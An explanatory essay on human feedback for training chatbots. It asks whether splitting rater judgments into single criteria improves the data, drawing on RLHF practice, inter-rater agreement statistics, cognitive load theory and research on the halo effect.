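# Does splitting human judgments of AI outputs into single criteria improve the feedback?

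## What raters of AI outputs are asked, and how their answers are measured

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge the chatbots' answers, and use those judgments in training. These people, whom the literature calls raters, annotators or labelers, can judge in two broad ways. They can give an overall judgment (often called "holistic"), which is one verdict on the whole answer, or criterion ratings, which are separate scores for individual qualities such as factual accuracy or clarity. Many researchers expect criterion ratings to make better feedback because the rater has less to think about at once.

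Some projects tell raters which criteria to use, and others don't. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a writer who took jobs from Mercor, a company that sells training data. On her first project, several hundred people invented questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. On the next, she rated chatbot conversations on several criteria, including how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that many projects leave the criteria unstated, especially when the raters are experts, and rely on training to infer what the raters valued.

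### From a judgment to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. This makes it fluent, but it also reproduces falsehoods and offensive material from the collection. The training that follows to correct this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

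About 40 contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons between two answers, and a ranking of nine contains 36. On these comparisons OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number. The numbers relate to the raters' choices by a simple formula:

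P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A's reward is one point higher, and to 0.88 if it is two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. In the last stage, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from changing too much. No rater sees the answers at this stage, so if the reward model has learned a mistake from its raters, the chatbot is trained toward that mistake too.

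Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that when several people judge the same answer, someone has to choose a rule for merging their verdicts, such as a majority vote.

Criteria can also enter the reward directly. In the usual form, an evaluator, typically another language model, scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, describes this method. Some tasks need no human judgment because a program can check the result. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of over 40,000 human comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives story writing as a task with no such check, since nobody can verify pace or creativity the way they can verify a sum.

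### One prompt, four protocols

Take the prompt "In two sentences, tell a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", and two answers.

Answer A: "Sunlight contains every colour. Air molecules scatter short wavelengths far more than long ones, which physicists call Rayleigh scattering. So blue light reaches you from all over the sky."

Answer B: "The sky is like a giant mirror. It looks blue because it shows us the colour of the sea!"

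Answer A is true, but it runs to three sentences and would lose most children. Answer B is short, clear and false. An imaginary rater who cares about truth above all might respond to four common protocols like this:

| Protocol | Question | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | How good is the answer, from 1 to 7? | 5 | 2 |
| Overall pairwise comparison | Which answer is better? | chosen | rejected |
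| Criterion ratings, each 0 to 4 | Accuracy | 4 | 0 |
| | Clarity for a child | 2 | 4 |
| | Following the instructions | 1 | 4 |
| Checklist | Is every statement true? | yes | no |
| | Would a ten-year-old know every word? | no | yes |
| | Does it have exactly two sentences? | no | yes |

The rater prefers A in both overall protocols, but her criterion ratings add up to 7 for A and 8 for B, and on the checklist B gets two yeses to A's one. The totals favor B even though she has not changed her mind, because plain addition counts a false explanation as no worse than an extra sentence. A different aggregation rule (the rule that turns several ratings into one score) could put A ahead.

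All four protocols have real counterparts. The InstructGPT contractors ranked answers for training, and for evaluation they also gave a 1-to-7 overall score and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer made up facts. Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference choose among six steps from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and justify the choice in 10 to 50 words. Raters for NVIDIA's earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used five-point scales to score helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The helpfulness score is in effect an overall judgment, and the other four are narrower. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) defines a checklist as a set of yes-or-no requirements for one instruction and counts an answer as acceptable only if it meets all of them, so both answers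 about the sky would fail.

According to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, almost everyone trains on pairwise choices, reduced to a winner and a loser, and keeps separate ratings as a supplement. Researchers have nonetheless split judgments into separate criteria from early on. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

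### Splitting the criteria, splitting the text, and showing a rubric

Researchers can also split a judgment by asking raters about one piece of the answer at a time instead of one quality at a time. A rater who marks each sentence of answer A as true or false is judging claim by claim, with truth as the only criterion.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, split both the criteria and the text being judged. Their raters marked irrelevance, repetition and incoherence within parts of sentences, factual errors sentence by sentence, and missing information for the answer as a whole. In another experiment, software instead of raters scored toxicity after every sentence, so only the text was split. The first experiment alone cannot show that separate criteria helped, because the raters also judged smaller pieces of text.

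Raters can be shown a rubric, a written set of criteria with descriptions of what meets them, and still give a single score. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from education research between holistic rubrics, where the rater applies all criteria together, and analytic rubrics, where the rater applies each one separately. If one group of raters gets no guidance and another gets five defined criteria to score, any improvement may come from the definitions rather than from the separate scoring.

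Existing data rarely isolate the effect of splitting judgments into single criteria. Huynh and colleagues compare overall and separate scores for the same school essays, but the scores come from different projects with different criteria. The overall rubric excluded spelling and grammar conventions, which the separate ratings included. Their second dataset, InfoBench, comes closer because the same three experts scored chatbot outputs from 1 to 5 overall and answered yes-or-no questions about each part of the instruction. But the two methods still differed in scale, and the overall scores used a general rubric while the yes-or-no questions were written for the task.

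### Agreement, stability and accuracy

Claims that one protocol gives "better" judgments usually rest on one of three measures. Agreement is how closely different raters' answers about the same item match. Stability is how closely one rater's answers match when they rate the same item again. Accuracy is how close ratings come to a standard set independently of the raters.

Agreement between raters is the easiest measure to collect and the one most often reported. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a comparison of preferences over text and speech, collects similar figures from earlier work: 73–77% for summaries, 63% for judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and 60% for music. It warns against comparing these figures directly. One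 reason is that agreement depends on how close the choices are. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) reviews an earlier project on summaries in which researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, about 80% of the easiest, and 95% of those they had discussed.

Raw agreement also includes luck, which Cohen's kappa is meant to remove. Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers. They make the same choice on 80 pairs, and each of them picks answer A 70 times. If they chose at random but kept these habits, both would pick A on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the pairs and both would pick B on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

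kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the choices are. If each rater picks A 90 times out of 100 and they still agree on 80 pairs, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to about −0.11. If both raters give the same answer every time, kappa is undefined. This happened on one question in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it knows of a user's preferences. Two annotators agreed in all 400 cases, but their agreement on the dominant answer doesn't show whether they would agree on exceptions. For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

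When most scores are close together, a few stray ratings lower weighted kappa, which affects any comparison between overall scores and criterion ratings. In the first round of HelpSteer2, weighted kappa was 0.465 for helpfulness and only 0.169 for coherence. Nearly all the answers in the final dataset were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so the lower kappa doesn't show that coherence is harder to judge.

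Filtering also changes measured agreement. NVIDIA's team clarified its guidelines, dropped raters who often disagreed with others, kept only the three ratings closest to each other, and removed answers on which raters still differed widely. Kappa for helpfulness rose to 0.791, but the team discarded about half of all the ratings. The 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference likewise covers only the data left after selecting for agreement, so neither number predicts how well two new raters would agree on a new answer.

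The stability of raters' judgments over time gets less attention because measuring it means paying people to do the same work twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days. They chose the same answer 68.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they should have known which they preferred.

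Ratings can be far less stable in individual cases. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The example comes from 44 cases selected for their inconsistency, so it doesn't show how often ratings vary this much. The researchers' explanation is that people give a number even when they have no opinion on what they are rating. They also note that stable ratings don't show that raters interpret a criterion the same way, since one rater may always take "helpful" to mean "informative" while another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

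Neither measure guarantees accuracy. Two raters who both find answer B charming will agree that it explains the sky better, and may agree again next week. Length is a common source of this kind of error. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people compare outputs of different intended quality, such as "excellent" and "good", and they tended to prefer the better one. The researchers then rewrote the weaker output in 300 comparisons to reverse which text was longer. They estimated that about 66% of the raters' advantage over chance was associated with length. If raters had picked the better text 80% of the time, or 30 points above chance, about 20 of those points would be associated with length. Experts can make similar errors. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* reports that even experts judge citations by shortcuts, and experts who use the same shortcut will agree with each other.

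### When disagreement is not error

Low agreement can be just as misleading. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters split over which answer was better in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, with the latter's filtered-out ratings restored. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

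Three of the researchers then read samples of these disputed pairs and sorted them by likely cause, with more than one cause allowed. Length was the most frequent cause, in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. For example, two answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32% of cases respectively, prompts open to more than one sensible reading in 20% and 22%, and errors in an answer in 14% and 24%. The team concludes that over 75% of the disagreements reflect taste or unclear prompts. The exact shares are uncertain, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts rather than asking the raters, and their agreement on the labels was moderate (kappa just under 0.6). But only a large error would overturn the main finding. Standard reward models picked a winner about as confidently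 on disputed pairs as on pairs where the raters had agreed.

Whether such disagreement is a fault depends on what raters are for. Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. Under *extension*, raters stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would. OpenAI's InstructGPT team worked this way. It said it was aligning the model to its own preferences, and it tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Under *evidence*, raters report on something outside the company, either a fact or what a community thinks. Under *authority*, raters' decision counts because of who they are. They form a representative group, something like a small legislature, whose verdict the company has agreed to accept.

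"Quality" then means different things for different questions about the same answer. A physicist's view should outweigh the majority's on whether air scatters blue light more than red, because that is a matter of evidence. Whether a chatbot may tell children something pretty but untrue is closer to a matter for authority, and physicists have no special standing on it. High agreement is a sensible goal when there is a single correct answer, as with facts or the designers' wishes. Coyne argues that agreement is the wrong test when raters represent a divided public, and that removing dissenters discards the information the ratings were meant to collect.

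### The case for splitting, in four premises

The usual argument for criterion ratings can be written as a chain:

1. Overall judgments overload raters.
2. Single criteria are easier to judge.
3. Easier judgments are better judgments.
4. Recombining the separate ratings keeps what mattered in the overall judgment.

Developers already act on the first premise. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's team showed raters two answers to each prompt instead of four to reduce cognitive load, the demand a task places on working memory. Showing fewer answers is a way to lighten the work without changing the criteria. Wu and colleagues argue more specifically that people struggle to compare whole answers when each has a different mixture of faults. The second premise depends on whether raters can judge each criterion separately or must keep them all in mind because each affects the others, which psychologists call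 element interactivity.

Wu and colleagues report that their raters agreed more on each type of error than on pairwise choices, which they attribute to the more concrete definitions. Higher agreement doesn't show that the judgments were more accurate. The split task also wasn't obviously less work. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, but raters marked and corrected one answer in the split task and compared four in the pairwise task.

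The fourth premise can fail even if the other three hold. The rater of the two answers about the sky judged every criterion correctly, and the total still favoured the false answer. Splitting may also raise agreement just because raters are no longer asked the question they disagree on. Two people who disagree about whether the long answer on necklaces is better may agree that it is long, and whoever sets the weights then decides how much length should count.

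Coyne recommends splitting for a reason that does not depend on the first three premises. If experts should judge facts and a cross-section of the public should judge offensiveness, one pool of raters giving one verdict cannot do both, however easy the task. Coyne would therefore give each separable quality its own raters, instructions and checks. Coyne acknowledges that the fourth premise still applies, because someone must decide how much each quality counts, which involves the same choice between extension, evidence and authority.

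## Cognitive load and element interactivity: when splitting should make a judgment easier

The case for splitting starts from the premises that overall judgments overload raters and that single criteria are easier to judge. Both draw on cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the late 1980s to explain why students can solve many practice problems yet learn little from them. Although the theory is about learning, it gives a way to predict which judgments splitting should make easier.

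As Sweller explained in *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design* (1994), long-term memory is vast, but working memory, where people think consciously, can handle only a few separate items at a time. Later estimates put the limit at two to four items when people have to do something with them rather than just remember them. People get around this limit with schemas, which are organized knowledge that lets them treat many details as one item. A practiced reader takes in whole words rather than letters, and a chess master can remember a position as one item when a beginner would have to remember each piece.

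The theory distinguishes two main sources of load. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself, and extraneous load comes from how the material or task is arranged. For example, when a textbook prints a geometry diagram above its written solution, students must match each line of the solution to the right angle in the diagram, which is not part of the geometry itself. The two loads add up, so a clumsy layout does little harm when the material is simple but can overwhelm students when it is demanding. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2017), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect*, cite experiments on learning computer programs in which the layout of the instructions affected learning only when the material was demanding.

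### Counting what people must hold together

In Sweller's account, material is demanding because of its element interactivity, which is the number of pieces of information a person must process at the same time because each makes sense only in relation to the others. Chen and colleagues contrast learning chemical symbols with solving an equation. A student can learn that Cu stands for copper without thinking about hydrogen, so learning all the symbols is a lot of work but never requires holding much in mind at once. The equation x − 3 = 2 has only five symbols, but a beginner can't solve it by considering them one at a time.

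Researchers estimate the count by listing everything a learner must attend to. For the problem "a/b = c, solve for a", the list includes the symbols and each step of multiplying the left side by b, doing the same to the right side to keep the two equal, and cancelling b on the left. One published count reaches 28 elements for a beginner. The count is 1 for someone fluent in algebra, because she retrieves the whole solution from memory as a single item.

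The count therefore depends on the person as well as the task, and researchers have to use a test or a teacher's opinion to estimate what the person knows. The count is also debatable. For example, researchers have counted four interacting elements in memorizing the formula for the area of a parallelogram, but only one in memorizing a much longer trigonometric identity, reasoning that students can learn each symbol of the identity separately. Because the counts are so rough, most experiments compare materials whose counts differ enormously.

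### Two answers, four criteria

Take the two answers about the blue sky again, with a fourth criterion for how interesting a child would find them:

| Criterion, each 0 to 4 | Answer A | Answer B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Clarity for a child | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Following the instructions | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Interest for a child | 2 | 3 | −1 |

A rater who compares two answers on four criteria makes eight assessments, but she can make them one after another. She can see that answer B is false without knowing how many sentences answer A has. The load is highest at the end, when she has to decide whether A's lead in accuracy outweighs B's lead on the other three criteria. She then has to keep four differences in mind at once, which is about as many items as working memory can handle. If she had a fixed weight for each criterion, she could keep a running total instead,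 but few people have such weights in mind.

Under a split protocol, the rater only writes down the eight scores, and a formula combines them. This spares her the cognitive load of weighing the criteria against each other, but how much it helps depends on the pair. If one answer is better on every criterion, there is nothing to trade off. A rater who cares about truth above all also gains little, because accuracy alone usually decides her choice.

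Splitting a judgment into criteria doesn't make a difficult criterion easy. If an answer contains thirty factual statements, someone still has to check all thirty. Most of them don't depend on one another, so checking them is like learning chemical symbols, which takes a long time but requires holding little in mind at once. Splitting the text itself may help here, and the DxHF interface does this by showing raters an answer as a list of separate claims. A mathematical proof is harder to divide because each step relies on earlier ones.

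Splitting can also add work. A rater who rereads both answers for each of the four criteria reads eight texts instead of two. If she doesn't reread, she rates the later criteria from memory, and her general impression may influence every score (the halo effect). This extra load is extraneous because it comes from the procedure, not the answers. An interface that shows both answers and the scores so far on one screen would reduce it.

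### When criteria depend on one another

The rater can work from four differences instead of eight scores only if the criteria are separable, meaning that the value of doing well on one doesn't depend on the level of another. In the simplest case, the gap in value between the answers is a weighted sum of the differences:

V(A) − V(B) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + w₃(a₃ − b₃) + w₄(a₄ − b₄)

Here a₁ to a₄ are answer A's scores, b₁ to b₄ are answer B's, and w₁ to w₄ are the weights. Once the rater knows the differences between the scores, she can forget the scores themselves.

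Suppose instead that clarity is worth something only if the answer is true, and truth only if the child can follow it. Multiplying accuracy by clarity is one way to express this. Answer A then gets 4 × 2 = 8, and answer B gets 0 × 4 = 0. Now lower both clarity scores by two points, to 0 for A and 2 for B. The differences in accuracy and clarity are the same as before, but the answers now tie at zero. The rater therefore can't choose between the answers from the differences alone and has to keep track of the scores themselves, up to eight of them.

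Raters most need help when criteria interact, because that is when overall judgments are most demanding. But splitting the judgment and combining the ratings in a weighted sum leaves out the interaction that made it demanding. A formula can include a product like the one above, but only if its designers already know which criteria interact and how.

### Isolated elements and the expertise reversal effect

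Pollock, Chandler and Sweller (2002) tested a teaching method close to splitting in *Assimilating complex information*. One group of students first studied the elements of complex material without the relations between them, and then studied the complete material. A control group studied the complete material both times. Over four experiments, novices learned more when they started with the isolated elements, while students who already knew more about the subject did about equally well either way. The benefit to novices is known as the isolated elements effect.

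*Interactions between the isolated–interactive elements effect and levels of learner expertise* (Blayney, Kalyuga and Sweller, 2010) made a similar comparison in a first-year accounting class. Less expert students learned more from isolated elements, and more expert students learned more from the complete version. *Using Cognitive Load Theory to Tailor Instruction* (2015), by the same researchers, added that most of this result came from the novices, and that the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant among the more expert students.

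For the new study, 171 accounting students solved problems in a spreadsheet, such as how much material a factory should buy for February's production. One group worked out intermediate results in separate cells before combining them. The other group had to type the entire calculation into a single cell. The researchers classed students as relative experts if they had answered at least three of five questions correctly beforehand. At the end of the session, everyone took a ten-question test, with these average scores:

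| Students | Separate cells | Single cell |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (110) | 5.98 | 5.15 |
| Relative experts (61) | 7.08 | 8.36 |
| Everyone (171) | 6.38 | 6.28 |

This time the relative experts did significantly better with the single cell, and the novices' advantage from separate cells could have been chance. Neither study alone established both effects. Blayney and colleagues point out that the later students knew more to begin with. They averaged 2.56 out of 5 on the preliminary test, compared with 1.60 in the earlier study, so even the "novices" may not have needed separate steps. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the results, and the theory doesn't specify how much knowledge makes separate steps unnecessary.

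In a second experiment with 85 students, one group got the format matched to their expertise, with separate cells for novices and the single cell for relative experts. The other group got one of the two formats at random. The matched students averaged 7.17 on the final test and the others 5.97, a significant difference. In the first experiment, the two formats had almost equal averages across all students. A company that tried splitting on a mixed group of raters could also find no overall effect, even if splitting helped some raters and hindered others.

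Psychologists call the wider pattern the expertise reversal effect. A method that helps novices helps less as they learn, and may eventually hinder them. Chen and colleagues review examples from engineering, statistics and literature. In one, people who knew little about Shakespeare's plays did better when modern English explanations accompanied each line, while Shakespeare experts did better with the explanations in footnotes.

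Chen and colleagues explain the reversal by element interactivity. A step-by-step solution gives a novice fewer elements to keep in mind at once. An expert already knows the solution as a single element, so comparing it with the one on the page adds more. In geometry experiments they describe, novices learning to solve problems did better with worked solutions than without them, but novices memorizing formulas did better when they produced the answers themselves. More knowledgeable students did better without the worked material on both tasks, perhaps because both had become simple for them.

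### What to expect from raters

Carried over to people who judge AI outputs, the theory gives the following predictions:

| Situation | Expected effect of splitting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer is better on some criteria | Easier judgments | A formula takes over the trade-off |
| One answer is better on every criterion | Little change | There is nothing to trade off |
| Raters are new to the task or subject | Larger gains | They have no schema that combines the criteria |
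| Raters are experts | Smaller gains, or losses | They already see the criteria as a whole, and separate questions add work |
| One criterion is hard to judge | No help with that criterion | Its difficulty doesn't come from the other criteria |
| Criteria interact | Easier judgments, but lost information | A weighted sum ignores combinations |

The prediction about experts depends on what they are expert in. A children's book editor may recognize a good explanation for a ten-year-old at once, without weighing clarity against length. A physicist can check the claim about scattering just as quickly but may not have a feel for what children understand. The physicist could therefore be an expert on one criterion for this prompt but a novice at combining all four.

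In the teaching experiments, students eventually put the elements back together themselves. Even those who used separate cells had to combine their intermediate results in a final formula. No rater does this in a purely split protocol, which is why it loses information. In a protocol closer to the two-phase lesson, raters would rate each criterion first and then give an overall verdict with those ratings still in view. The theory suggests that novices in particular would benefit from that order.

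### From learning to judging

Results about learning may not carry over to judging. Teaching experiments measure what students can do later, while a rater only needs to be right at the time. The most direct test comes from job analysis, in which people rate what a job involves so that employers can design hiring tests or training.

*Holistic versus Decomposed Rating Scales* (2003) describes an experiment with 303 undergraduates at Virginia Tech. Each student completed two rating scales, one with 17 overall items and one with 160 narrower items that had been pilot-tested to make sure they correlated with the overall ones. The students completed both scales twice, once normally and once while remembering an eight-digit number. If overall judgments take up more working memory than narrower ones, remembering the number should disrupt them more.

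Students' ratings with and without a number to remember correlated at .74 for the overall items and .66 for the narrower ones, so the overall ratings were more stable. But agreement between students fell only on the overall items. With the number to remember, agreement on those items was .33 on an index where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means answers as scattered as random ones. This was significantly lower than in the other three conditions, which didn't differ significantly from one another.

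Both results could be true if students under pressure fell back on their own general impressions. Each student would then answer much as before, but different students would have different impressions. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the length of the split scale could also explain the results. Rating 160 items is tiring, which could make answers less stable whatever the load on memory. Students also had to remember the number for much longer, and some may have given up partway through, leaving them with less load than intended. Rating a chatbot answer on four or five criteria would cause far less of these problems.

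Splitting also can't help much unless the parts are simpler than the whole. Sanchez and Levine, in *The Impact of Raters' Cognition on Judgment Accuracy*, had 86 workers in three occupations rate either their job as a whole or its separate tasks. Rating the tasks separately generally improved rating quality when the tasks were less complex than the job. Criteria for AI outputs don't always meet this condition. Someone may find it very hard to say which of two medical answers is more accurate, but easy to say which she would rather receive, only because she leaves accuracy out of that choice.

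The evidence on expertise is more mixed than the teaching experiments suggest. Morgeson, Spitzmuller and colleagues (2014), in *Pay Attention! The Liabilities of Respondent Experience and Carelessness*, asked 108 managers at a government agency to rate the overall importance of eight parts of their job, such as customer service and office management, and to rate the 94 specific tasks that belonged to these parts. The average of the task ratings for each part correlated only moderately with its overall rating, at .46 to .62.

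The researchers then tested whether three kinds of relevant experience affected how well the two ratings matched. They found small to moderate effects in 12 of 24 tests, and in 11 of those 12 the match was weaker for more experienced managers. Morgeson and colleagues suggest that experienced people rely on mental shortcuts for overall ratings, while newer people think through the individual tasks first. If so, experts may need splitting more than novices do, contrary to the prediction from the expertise reversal effect.

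However, the same results would appear if experienced managers knew which tasks mattered most and gave them more weight, because the average counted every task equally. In that case the overall ratings would be better. The researchers had no independent standard of accuracy to decide between the two explanations, and they argue that job analysis has none. They did find that carelessness weakened the match between overall and split ratings. The questionnaire included three invented duties, and the ratings of managers who called these duties important matched less well. Disagreement can therefore come from inattention as well as overload, and splitting wouldn't necessarily fix inattention, particularly if it makes the questionnaire longer.

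The third premise, that easier judgments are better judgments, also has a counterexample. In a 2011 thesis, Vanhove compared a traditional rating format with "distributional" ratings, in which raters estimate how often someone performs at each level instead of giving one typical score. Supporters had expected the distributional format to reduce cognitive load, but raters who used it experienced significantly more. They also agreed with one another more and were more accurate, though the gain in accuracy was too small to matter much in practice. The extra effort may have gone into thinking about the question.

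### Measuring cognitive load

To claim that one protocol is less demanding than another, researchers need a way to measure load. De Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, argues that the usual methods are weak. In many studies, researchers infer from low test scores that students' load was too high. That reasoning would fit almost any result, so it can't count as evidence for the theory.

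Other researchers ask people how hard they worked, usually with a single question. The educational psychologist Fred Paas introduced the most common version in 1992, with a nine-point scale for mental effort. De Jong found later versions with five, seven, ten and 100 points. People rated effort on some and difficulty on others, and the two ratings can give opposite results.

Load ratings also have no fixed meaning. In one of Pollock and colleagues' experiments, the group that learned best rated its load at about 3 out of 7, while in another team's experiment, the group that learned worst rated its load at 2.5 out of 7. We can't tell whether either of two groups was overloaded by comparing them, because overload means exceeding a limit. De Jong also lists fourteen studies in which one group outperformed another but the two reported similar loads.

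People also usually rate their load only once, after they have finished, so the rating may not reflect a brief overload. A rater might find eight assessments easy and be overwhelmed only in the few seconds when she weighs them against one another. She could then give the whole task a low rating, even though, according to the theory, the problem occurs in those seconds.

Reported effort is hard to interpret because effort can also be useful. Cognitive load researchers introduced a third category, germane load, for the effort that goes into learning. When people do better, researchers can attribute the improvement to lower extraneous load if reported effort fell, or to higher germane load if it rose. De Jong objects that such explanations come after the fact and that the definitions are close to circular. Raters who report more effort under one protocol may likewise be struggling with the procedure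 or thinking harder about the answers.

Defenders of the theory have replied to some of these criticisms. Paas and colleagues maintain that the single question is reliable because students' ratings of different problems are consistent. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was .90 in one study and .82 in another. De Jong responds that this consistency may reflect differences between students, some of whom report more effort whatever the problem.

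Sweller has since defined all three kinds of load in terms of element interactivity. Researchers can estimate element interactivity before an experiment instead of inferring it from the results, which partly answers the charge of circularity. But it doesn't capture some sources of difficulty. De Jong gives the example of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs. Children found the puzzle considerably harder when the disks had to end up spread over all the pegs than when they had to end up on one, although both versions took the same number of moves.

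Researchers are still looking for better measures of cognitive load. In *Measuring Cognitive Load* (2021), Ouwehand, Kroef and colleagues, including Paas, asked whether there are more valid alternatives to the usual rating scales. *Assessing Cognitive Load* (2022), a collection Paas co-edited, includes work on a questionnaire for several dimensions of load, a comparison of self-reports with objective measures, and a paper on the difference between making an effort and experiencing load.

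Another way to measure load is to give people a simple second task, such as reacting when the screen changes color. Slower reactions mean the main task is taking up more of their capacity. De Jong notes that this method captures load as it occurs, but that researchers rarely use it. The eight-digit number in *Holistic versus Decomposed Rating Scales* was a related device, but it was meant to add load. A more direct test of the second premise would compare raters' reaction times while they give overall judgments with their reaction times while they rate single criteria.

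## Whether raters can keep criteria apart

Splitting a judgment yields separate information only if raters judge each criterion independently. If a rater likes an answer and therefore scores it high on accuracy, clarity and tone, her three ratings just repeat her overall verdict. Adding the ratings up also doesn't cancel errors that all go in the same direction.

In the halo effect, a rater's general impression, or one striking feature, can influence their ratings on separate criteria. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces the idea to research Edward Thorndike published in 1920 on raters' tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior.

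Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, distinguish a weak form of the effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people use their general impression to fill gaps in what they know. A rater who can't check a claim, for example, may assume that a well-written answer is probably true. In the strong form, the impression changes how people rate even things they can see clearly. Better information should help with the weak form but not the strong one.

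### Why a high correlation doesn't prove a halo

Ratings of different qualities usually rise and fall together. A halo effect would cause this, but so would a real connection between the qualities, since a careful writer tends to get the facts right and explain them clearly.

Suppose raters judge accuracy and clarity perfectly, and the two qualities really do correlate at 0.5. The ratings will then correlate at 0.5 as well. Now suppose the two qualities are unrelated, but a confident tone raises both ratings equally. If tone varies as much as each quality does and is unrelated to both, then

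correlation = variance from tone / (variance from the quality + variance from tone) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

The correlation is the same in both cases, although tone accounts for half the variation in the second set of ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson add a third possibility, that raters have different standards. A college football player may like people with a hearty manner and find muscular men handsome, while a drama student may prefer wit and a lean look. If hearty men tend to be muscular and witty men lean, each student's ratings of likability and looks will correlate, even though neither judgment influenced the other.

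More elaborate statistics don't settle whether raters can keep criteria apart. Saal and colleagues found four measures of halo in articles from three years. Three of them are the correlations between criteria, how few underlying factors could account for the ratings, and how little one rater's scores for one person vary. A real connection between the qualities would affect all three. The fourth is whether a rater places a particular person higher or lower than other raters do, which could also reflect different standards. A 1949 study they cite found that the correlation between two traits also seemed to depend on how far apart they were on the rating form.

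*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) studied language models that score school essays. It measured halo by statistically removing each essay's general quality and each rater's severity, then correlating what was left of the ratings for different criteria. For the same human raters, these correlations ranged from .00 to .26 when the calculation included only people, and from .36 to .59 when it also included the models. Sunkavalli concludes that halo figures can't be compared between studies that calculate them differently.

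To show a halo, researchers have to change one feature, keep another the same, and see whether ratings of the unchanged feature move.

### A warm lecturer and a cold one

Nisbett and Wilson did this with 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan. Each student watched one of two seven-minute interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian with a fairly pronounced accent. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed discussions with his students. In the other he was cold and said he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

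Students who saw the warm version liked the lecturer better, rating him 5.48 on average on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.18 among those who saw the cold version. The students also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as appealing or irritating. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and about half found his accent appealing. Most who saw the cold version found his appearance and mannerisms irritating, and the overwhelming majority found his accent irritating. All three differences were much too large to be due to chance (t = 4.71 for appearance, 4.06 for mannerisms and 3.78 for accent).

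The lecturer might have smiled more when he was acting warm, so the researchers showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students. Their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions. This check couldn't cover his accent, which might have been softer in the warm interview.

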